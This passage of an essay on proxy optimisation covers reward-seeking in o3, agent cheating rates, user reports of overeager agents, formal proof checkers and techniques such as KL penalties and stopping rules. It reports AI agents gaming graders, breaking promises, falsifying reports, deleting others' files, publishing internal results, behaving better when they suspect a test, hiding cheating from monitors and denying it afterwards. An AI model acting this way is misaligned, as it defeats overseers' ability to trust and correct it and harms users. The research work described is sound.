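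### Does training teach models to pursue the score itself?

An agent might overstep because it is eager to finish the user's task. It might also have learned in training to care about its score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. These two motives usually produce the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its developers or its grader by changing what it believed about each, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers,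 and the second if it follows the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The promise-breaking rates were:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
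|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was almost always honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who tested it in that condition might have concluded that it was trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same widening gap.

A model might follow the grader in these tests because the invented documents made dishonesty seem normal. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its supposed preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests and weak or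 uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

The finding concerns unfinished versions of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so both results may be correct, but vigji's result means that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

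One explanation for the difference between runs is that some training is more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for how traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across all the training tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

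Training on more environments can favour a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a developer divides training equally among a number of environments, and each has its own trick, which the model tries in 1% of its attempts there. The model also tries a general strategy, working out what the grader checks and then satisfying it, in 0.05% of its attempts in every environment. With 10 environments, each trick accounts for 0.1% of all attempts, so training reinforces it twice as often as the general strategy. With 100 environments, each trick accounts for only 0.01%, and training reinforces the general strategy five times as often. Training reinforces them equally often at 20 environments, or at 200 if the general strategy is ten times rarer.

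*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, found a similar trade-off in a toy model, where sufficiently varied training could produce reward-seeking almost regardless of how rare it was at the start. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual way to correct a model that has learned to pursue one flawed proxy for the intended goal. Such training includes situations where pursuing the proxy conflicts with pursuing the goal. But a model that tracks the grader can earn full reward in those situations too, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

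Doing what users want also works across environments if the graders reward it, so the argument doesn't show that varied training always produces reward-seekers. It suggests that the outcome depends on how often graders reward something other than the intended behaviour, and on which strategy the model tries more often at the start.

### How often do released agents overstep?

The most recent comparison across companies is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray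 Swan's measure of reward hacking thus includes crossing boundaries and doing damage as well as fooling a scorer.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports how often AI agents cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, while Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

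Such large differences between capable models suggest that a developer can build a strong agent that rarely cheats on tasks like these. This is consistent with AISI's own security tests, in which the rate of attempted cheating showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes the differences largely to how each company trains its models.

It is harder to say how much the leading models have improved. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In an evaluation cited by Højmark and colleagues, the research organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same software. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% appears much lower than both, but part of the difference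 may come from the three tests, which used different tasks and definitions of cheating.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of a model stating that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. When a grader's stated preference conflicted with a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still guess that an unfamiliar scenario is artificial. A reward-seeking model that guessed correctly would rarely cheat in the tests, much as the late version of o3 kept its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

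Reports from users avoid this problem, because they come from real work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier sorted them into categories and could assign more than one to the same report:

| Label | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
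| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% |
| Test tampering | 1.2% |

Overeagerness broadly means doing more than the user asked for. It is about seven times as common in the collection as reward hacking, and would still be at least four times as common if reward hacking were defined to include metric spoofing and test tampering. The classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 78.8% of the reports, significant in 17.1% and severe in 3.4%.

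These figures can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Nobody has verified the reports either. The published ones come from sites popular with programmers and AI enthusiasts, such as GitHub and Hacker News, and the project left out any that its classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence. People can also report only what they notice. A user will probably notice a deleted folder but may never discover that an agent wrote code to satisfy a particular test, so the collection may understate reward hacking compared with overeagerness. It does show that a measure of cheating on tests would miss much of what users complain about.

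Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably uncover the hidden cases. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either.

### What developers tell agents about how far to go

Instructions written to improve an agent's performance tell it to keep going. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, which Lee and colleagues quote, includes the instruction to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". OpenAI credits this and a few other reminders with an improvement of close to 20% on an internal test of software repairs. The instructions in one set-up for automated research include "never stop, never ask for input".

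OpenAI and Anthropic both limit persistence in their general rules of conduct. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, an agent should work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers permitted sub-goals and side effects, and check with the user before going beyond it. The agent should avoid unrequested side effects, especially irreversible ones, and tell the user about those it can't avoid. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude warns that when Claude meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a denied permission, it should not talk itself into cheating or into believing that a safeguard doesn't apply. The constitution says that reporting that a task is impossible as specified is much better than getting around a safeguard.

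Under such rules, an agent may persist as long as it likes within its permitted scope but should stop at the edge. In the simple calculation, this amounts to reducing h to zero without limiting k. Written rules evidently influence behaviour but don't guarantee it. Claude Opus 5.5 followed its constitution when it reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's runs, although the instructions for those runs also told agents to abort if they couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's long-running model went against the Model Spec when it published results that it had orders to keep internal. AISI's tests found that Claude Mythos Preview, which was released after the constitution, also sometimes tried to cheat.

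A rule about whose instructions take priority wouldn't settle every case. Developers train models to put the user's instructions above text in documents, which protects against hidden commands in a web page or a file. Under this rule, OpenAI's long-running model should have ignored the benchmark's request for a public submission. But in Lee and colleagues' tasks, the legal hold and the privacy policy were in documents, and an agent that put the user's instruction first would violate them. The agent has to judge whether a document contains a legitimate limit on its work or an instruction it has no reason to follow, and pressure to finish the task gives it a reason to judge wrongly.

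Companies also let developers choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. This setting might also affect how strongly the model optimises its objective, but none of these studies compared cheating rates at different settings. Vaid ran both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Extra reasoning could increase cheating by giving a model more chances to find an unwanted route, or reduce it by giving the model more chances to identify a rule against that route. Lower effort may make cheating harder to detect. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and AISI found that it rarely wrote down any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating.

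## Can the objective be made good enough to pursue at full strength?

Changing the label in the hospital software helped the sickest patients more than any weaker use of the old label could have. Some developers apply the same approach as a general policy, fixing the objective when results disappoint and keeping the optimiser strong. Limiting the optimiser usually gives up part of the benefit, as stopping at four draws did in Gans's example. How well this policy works depends on how exactly people can specify what they want, and in a few fields they can do so almost exactly.

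### Games and proofs

In a board game, the rules define winning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only reward, so it could not earn reward for a win that didn't count. But that objective is exactly right only for someone who wants the program to win. The maker of a chess app for beginners wants customers to enjoy their games and learn something, and a program that beats them easily every time doesn't help them do either.

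Mathematics has an objective that is almost as exact. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean, mathematicians' favourite program for this, has a small component called the kernel that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Writing such proofs used to be very slow, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI made the process practical, and Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

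AI search against this kind of checker has settled major open problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their minus signs on larger grids too, but computers have fast methods only for the determinant. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method for computing the permanent exists using only additions and multiplications.

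Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) compares the two results. For an n × n grid, Anthropic proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k·log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. Both proofs come with Lean versions. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, calls Anthropic's theorem the year's most important in the field so far.

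In a search like this, a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In Stroebl and colleagues' model, programs that passed only after many attempts were suspect because the tests let some wrong programs through. If a checker accepts no wrong proofs, a proof found on the millionth attempt is as sound as one found on the first.

### Repairing the checker

Lean's kernel is software, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

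They could act so quickly partly because the error was unmistakable. A proof of a contradiction is wrong regardless of opinion, but people can argue for months about whether a reward model overrates friendly answers.

The false proof also passed an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Independent checkers protect well against accidents. If each misses one bad proof in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But a search for something that both accept targets exactly those exceptions, so redundancy protects less against an optimiser than the multiplication suggests.

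By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has its own formal proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure as long as the underlying set theory is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers also translated it into another programming language. The same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

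Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### Proving the right statement

A checker confirms that a proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

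That mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of the statement will ever pass, but a mistake in the other direction is worse. If a statement's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, a few lines will prove it, even though it applies to no actual number. When a system may adjust the statement while it searches for a proof, the search favours statements that are too weak. Fixing the statement before the search begins removes that bias.

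The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much the formal version matters. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had code. We can't infer the error rate in the rest from this, because hardly anyone had read them. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

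A paper's Lean code also doesn't necessarily cover its main claim. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

Checking a statement can be a large job. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that experts haven't yet added to Lean's trusted library. The classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 essential lines. Xena notes that the best evidence for the wording of the classification is that a system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that the list doesn't leave out a group, since an incomplete list would make the statement false and unprovable, but it is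 no evidence against a definition so broad that everything satisfies it.

Even a correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the argument in the published paper works. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change its meaning to get it accepted. Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where they find that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular theorem. Once the formal statement is right, readers can rely on the Lean proof to know that the theorem is true, but not to know whether the published argument works.

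### Solved problems as a proxy

Even a perfect test of whether a theorem has been proved may be the wrong objective. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

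This is a causal failure, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because mathematicians could hardly reach one without developing ideas that others could study. AI systems can increase the number of solved problems without adding much to anyone's understanding. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

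In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He argues that the standard of understanding has shifted before, for example when the classification of finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. People may likewise need time to interpret what an AI system produces. AI may also be able to help with the explaining. According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

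A developer could repair the objective by rewarding clear explanations as well as valid proofs. But a proof checker can't score explanations, so human readers or a model of their judgement would have to, and the exact objective would become partly a learned proxy. A weaker search would produce fewer unread proofs but wouldn't make any of them clearer. It might help with another of the medallists' complaints, that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for crediting earlier work.

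### Tests as a partial specification

Success is harder to check for software than for proofs, but easier than for chat. A test checks a program's behaviour on particular inputs, so passing a set of tests may not show that the program works on other inputs. Tests can also include requirements that nobody asked for.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, was for a while the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. As Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required an implementation detail that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for extra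 features.

Stroebl and colleagues studied tests that accept wrong programs, but tests that reject correct ones also distort optimisation. The flawed problems in OpenAI's audit make up 82 of the full 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every solution written from the description alone, a model that solved the other 418 would score 83.6%. It could score higher only by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the original fix. Near the top, a developer who pushed for more points would mostly be selecting models that remember the fixes.

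In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written description. The correct pass rate is zero, because a model can pass only by going against the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, and letting the model flag a problem for a human sharply reduced it. GPT-5 is now an old model, and later ones vary greatly, but the method still works as a check on the objective because it needs no human judge.

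Cognition, which makes coding agents, set a target closer to what people want. Its FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026) grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer can reject code that passes every test because it is unreadable or hides the symptom of a bug without fixing the cause. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. But maintainers can't review the millions of attempts a training run produces, so a developer who wanted to train on this standard would need an automatic substitute for their judgement.

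Another repair is to add a monitor that looks for cheating. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* reports results for an AI judge that reads records of coding agents' work, including hacks that researchers had asked for. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the judge caught 62% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. A much smaller and cheaper detector caught 83% with the reasoning and 9% without it. If a team discards the runs that such a monitor flags and trains on the rest, training will reinforce the hacks that the monitor missed. The monitor is more useful for alerting people that the tests need repair.

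### Measures for products

No test suite exists to check whether a newsletter or search page is good. Companies that run many experiments on users usually choose between versions using an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure chosen in advance and meant to predict long-term success from short-term data. They add guardrail metrics, such as loading time or the number of people who unsubscribe, which must not get worse.

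Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) a bug that made Microsoft's search engine Bing return very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Either metric would have been a very bad objective. Bing's team preferred sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back.

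The same book describes how Amazon tried both a limit and a better objective. The company credited each email campaign with the revenue from people who clicked through. Since more email always brings in some revenue, this measure encouraged teams to send too much. Amazon first capped how often a customer could receive email. Later it changed the measure to subtract an estimate of the future revenue lost from each unsubscription. Even with that loss set at only a few dollars, more than half the campaigns turned out to lose money. The cap had reduced the volume of email but gave Amazon no way to tell which campaigns weren't worth sending.

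If nobody can agree on a price for lost subscribers, a team can set a minimum instead. Let A be the metric it wants to raise, G the guardrail metric and c the lowest acceptable value of G. The team chooses the policy π that maximises A(π) subject to G(π) ≥ c. The standard method combines them into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = A(π) + μ·(G(π) − c), with μ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier μ is an adjustable weight on the guardrail metric. The optimiser chooses π to maximise L. A second process then raises μ if G is below the minimum and lowers it if G is above, though never below zero.

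Suppose a company sends x emails a week. Every 100 subscribers then make 60x − 5x² visits, and 99 − x per cent of subscribers are still there after a month. The company wants as many visits as possible while keeping at least 97% of its subscribers. For a given μ, the best number of emails is (60 − μ)/10. If the company starts at μ = 0 and each time raises μ by 5 for every percentage point of shortfall, it gets:

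| Round | Multiplier μ | Emails per week | Visits | Subscribers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 180 | 93% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 160 | 95% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 135 | 96% |
| 4 | 35 | 2.5 | 119 | 96.5% |
| Eventually | 40 | 2 | 100 | 97% |

The final multiplier also measures the trade-off between visits and subscribers. At the solution, allowing the loss of another tenth of a percentage point of subscribers would add about 4 visits, so managers can decide whether the guardrail is worth forgoing those visits.

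A fixed weight of 40 would also have led the company to send 2 emails a week. But if a redesign doubled the visits that any number of emails brings, the company would send 4 a week under the fixed weight and keep only 95% of its subscribers. With the adjustable multiplier, the weight would rise to 80 and the company would still send 2 emails a week. This adjustment is useful when an optimiser keeps getting stronger, because a penalty that was once large enough can become too small.

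Guardrails have weaknesses too. They usually apply to averages, so they don't protect every user. In the earlier chatbot example, the honest answer scored 0.8 on the primary signal and the flattering one 0.6. A developer who maximises approval while keeping the average primary score at 0.75 or more gets a chatbot that flatters in a quarter of its answers. Guardrails can also miss small losses that add up. If an experiment can't detect a fall of 0.3%, ten launches that each pass the guardrail can together lower the metric by 3%.

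Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to limit proxy rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained a small language model on everyday conversations with two rewards, one for using the same words as a human reply and one for matching its intention, such as asking a question. As the rewards increased, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. The level at which one reward stopped being useful depended on the level of the other, so testing each reward alone gave the wrong limits. When the researchers found the best combination of reward levels and constrained training to keep to it, the model avoided the decline that occurred when the rewards had fixed weights.

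Finding that combination required the evaluation score, which was calculated automatically in the experiment. A product team would usually have to pay people to provide it. The study also makes the two positions harder to separate, because a ceiling on each reward is a limit on optimisation written into the objective.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Every method so far requires someone to notice what is missing from the objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tried to make a system allow for omissions that nobody had noticed. Their system treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended goal. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

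P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V).

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in those situations, and β measures how reliably designers choose well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The paper's main example is a robot whose designer tests it on a map with dirt paths and grass, and which later meets lava. Suppose the designer can either penalise grass, which sends the robot along the dirt path, or ignore it, which sends the robot over the grass. In made-up numbers, the path is worth 8 and the grass route is worth 5 if walking on grass does damage, or 9 if it doesn't. With β = 1, the designer penalises grass with a probability of 95% in the first case and 27% in the second. A robot that began with even odds and then saw a penalty on grass would put the probability that walking on grass does damage at 78%.

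Lava is different because the test map had none, so any number the designer wrote for it would have led to the same behaviour. A stated penalty of zero is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, and the robot still gives even odds that it is harmless. If crossing is worth 10 when the lava is harmless and −100 when it isn't, the expected value of crossing is −45, so the robot takes a detour worth 8, though it would cross if it took its stated reward literally.

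The same reasoning applies to a coding agent. A user who writes "make the tests pass" is probably thinking of ordinary repairs, so the instruction isn't evidence that they would approve of deleting the tests.

An agent that maximises the expected value calculated this way is still optimising at full strength, but for a better objective. In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule, scoring each plan by the worst of the likely rewards, and the robot avoided the lava. Such a rule will also keep a robot away from harmless things that are new to it. Both rules depend on the list of possible true rewards, and neither gives the robot a reason to avoid lava if every candidate on the list treats lava as safe.

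### Where full strength is justified

Full-strength optimisation is easiest to defend when a false success is either nearly impossible or easy to discover and undo. Examples include formal proofs of a fixed statement, searches for a better move in a game, and searches for a shorter delivery route when anyone can add up the distance. Chat, feeds and most software projects don't meet this condition, because people care about things that the measure omits. A separate problem for very capable systems is how much information a safe objective would have to contain.

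Even an objective that seems exact can leave out something people care about. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may rewrite a program freely as long as the program's output stays the same. Compilers have therefore deleted code that wiped a password from memory, because the wiping had no effect on the output. Programmers also cared about what an attacker could read afterwards, which the rule didn't cover.

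Teams can often separate the part of a task that can be specified exactly from the rest. For example, an AI system could search without limit for a faster version of a function, as long as it had to prove that the new version is equivalent to the original. People would decide what the function should do.

A team can test whether an objective is ready by looking for ways to exploit it before relying on it. After the Collatz incident, a researcher at OpenAI used a security-focused AI to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, which Lean's developers fixed. A team can check a test suite in a similar way by including impossible tasks, since any solution that passes reveals a gap in the tests.

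The team should also have experts examine a random sample of the outputs that the checker accepted. If all 300 outputs in a sample are correct, the rate of false acceptances is below 1% with about 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, accepting outputs is still worthwhile overall unless an error does at least 99 times as much harm as a success does good. The sample must come from the system running at the strength the team plans to use, because strong selection can make a rare fault common, as it did in Gans's example.

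## How can optimisation be stopped before the proxy fails?

A team that can't repair its proxy can still limit how far training or selection optimises it. In Gans's example, the limit was four draws, but Gans had written down the true quality of every answer, and a real developer has to set the limit with less information.

### The KL penalty

The usual limit is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues call a fixed divergence budget the consensus recipe for training language models after their initial stage. If r(y) is the proxy score of output y, training with a KL penalty maximises

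Σ π(y)·r(y) − (1/β)·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

This is the training problem from Gans's example with β in place of 1/λ, so a higher β means more optimisation pressure. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier c for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

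r(y) − (1/β)·(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + c = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the total of π₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)) over all outputs. This has the form of Bayes' rule, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains. The reference policy acts as the prior and the score as the evidence, so β expresses how much the developer trusts the score.

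For Gans's three answers, the formula gives:

| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Rare answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 31% | practically 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

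Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(β × the difference in their scores). The good answer scores 0.14 higher than the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's odds against it halve each time β rises by about 5. The rare answer scores only 0.02 higher than the good one, so its odds against the good answer double each time β rises by about 35, and it doesn't become more likely than the good answer until β reaches 160. Over a wide range of β, training therefore removes mediocre answers and barely increases the rare one.

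The range is wide because the proxy's worst mistake is small. If the rare answer scored 1.00 instead of 0.64, best-of-n would behave exactly as before, because the order of the scores wouldn't change. But at β = 10 the penalised model would give the rare answer 59% of the time, and average quality would be 0.579, well below its starting value. A developer therefore needs some idea of how large the proxy's errors are to choose β, and Aouad and colleagues' rule for matching the budget to the data doesn't provide this.

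### Stopping when the gains slow down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping point from a bound on how wrong the proxy could be. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies serve as coordinates, and the set of all possible policies forms a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, so the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

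An optimiser that always takes the steepest route starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises, provided θ is less than 90°. Eventually some frequency reaches zero, and the route hits a face and then follows it. The proxy still rises, though more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the route follows the proxy's direction until it reaches the face, then turns by 70°. The proxy then rises at cos 70°, or 34%, of its former rate. If the true reward's direction is 30° from the proxy's on the side away from the turn, it is 100° from the new route, so true reward falls. If it is 30° off on the other side, it is 40° from the new route, so true reward keeps rising.

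The rule is to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its initial rate. When θ is 30°, the threshold is 50% of the initial rate, so the optimiser stops at the face in both cases. The two cases look the same from the proxy alone, so the rule gives up further gain in one to avoid the loss in the other. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the true reward cannot have fallen before the optimiser stops.

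Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share isn't an estimate for real products, because it depends on the proxies they chose, which were blends of the true reward and a random one. The rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

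The rule would be hard to use on a language model because there are too many frequencies to list, and estimating them from sample runs may take a lot of compute and give noisy results. A team could estimate θ by having experts score some behaviour, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

### Measuring where the peak is

A team that can get true scores for some outputs can search directly for the strength of selection at which true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. The algorithm takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. It then calculates how average true quality changes with the strength of selection and finds the strength at which the slope is zero.

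HedgeTune can set n in best-of-n, but n is a crude control. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), so it can draw many candidates without always returning the top one. In best-of-Poisson, the number of candidates is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores are spread evenly, the resulting output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalised distribution with the same average score. A developer can therefore imitate penalised training at many strengths without retraining the model.

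In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's judgements, and searched over different settings for the peak in quality instead of using HedgeTune. The search found the peak where quality rose and then fell, but where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was no selection.

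The search relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose a model produces four kinds of output, which have true quality 0, 1, 0 and 1 in order of rising proxy score and make up 90%, 9%, 0.99% and 0.01% of its output. The average quality under best-of-n is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. For best-of-n, average quality is guaranteed to have at most one turning point if quality rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases. A team should therefore plot average quality over the whole range of selection strengths it might use, and not just solve for a point where the curve is flat.

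Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an AI judge or a larger reward model to provide the true scores. The limit on optimisation is then only as accurate as those scores. If the judge also scores flattery too highly, the measured peak will come at a higher level of optimisation than the real one.

### Reward models that disagree

Comparing several imperfect scorers can show where a proxy is unreliable, even without true scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then compared three ways to combine their scores (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). The first uses the average, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a multiple of the variance.

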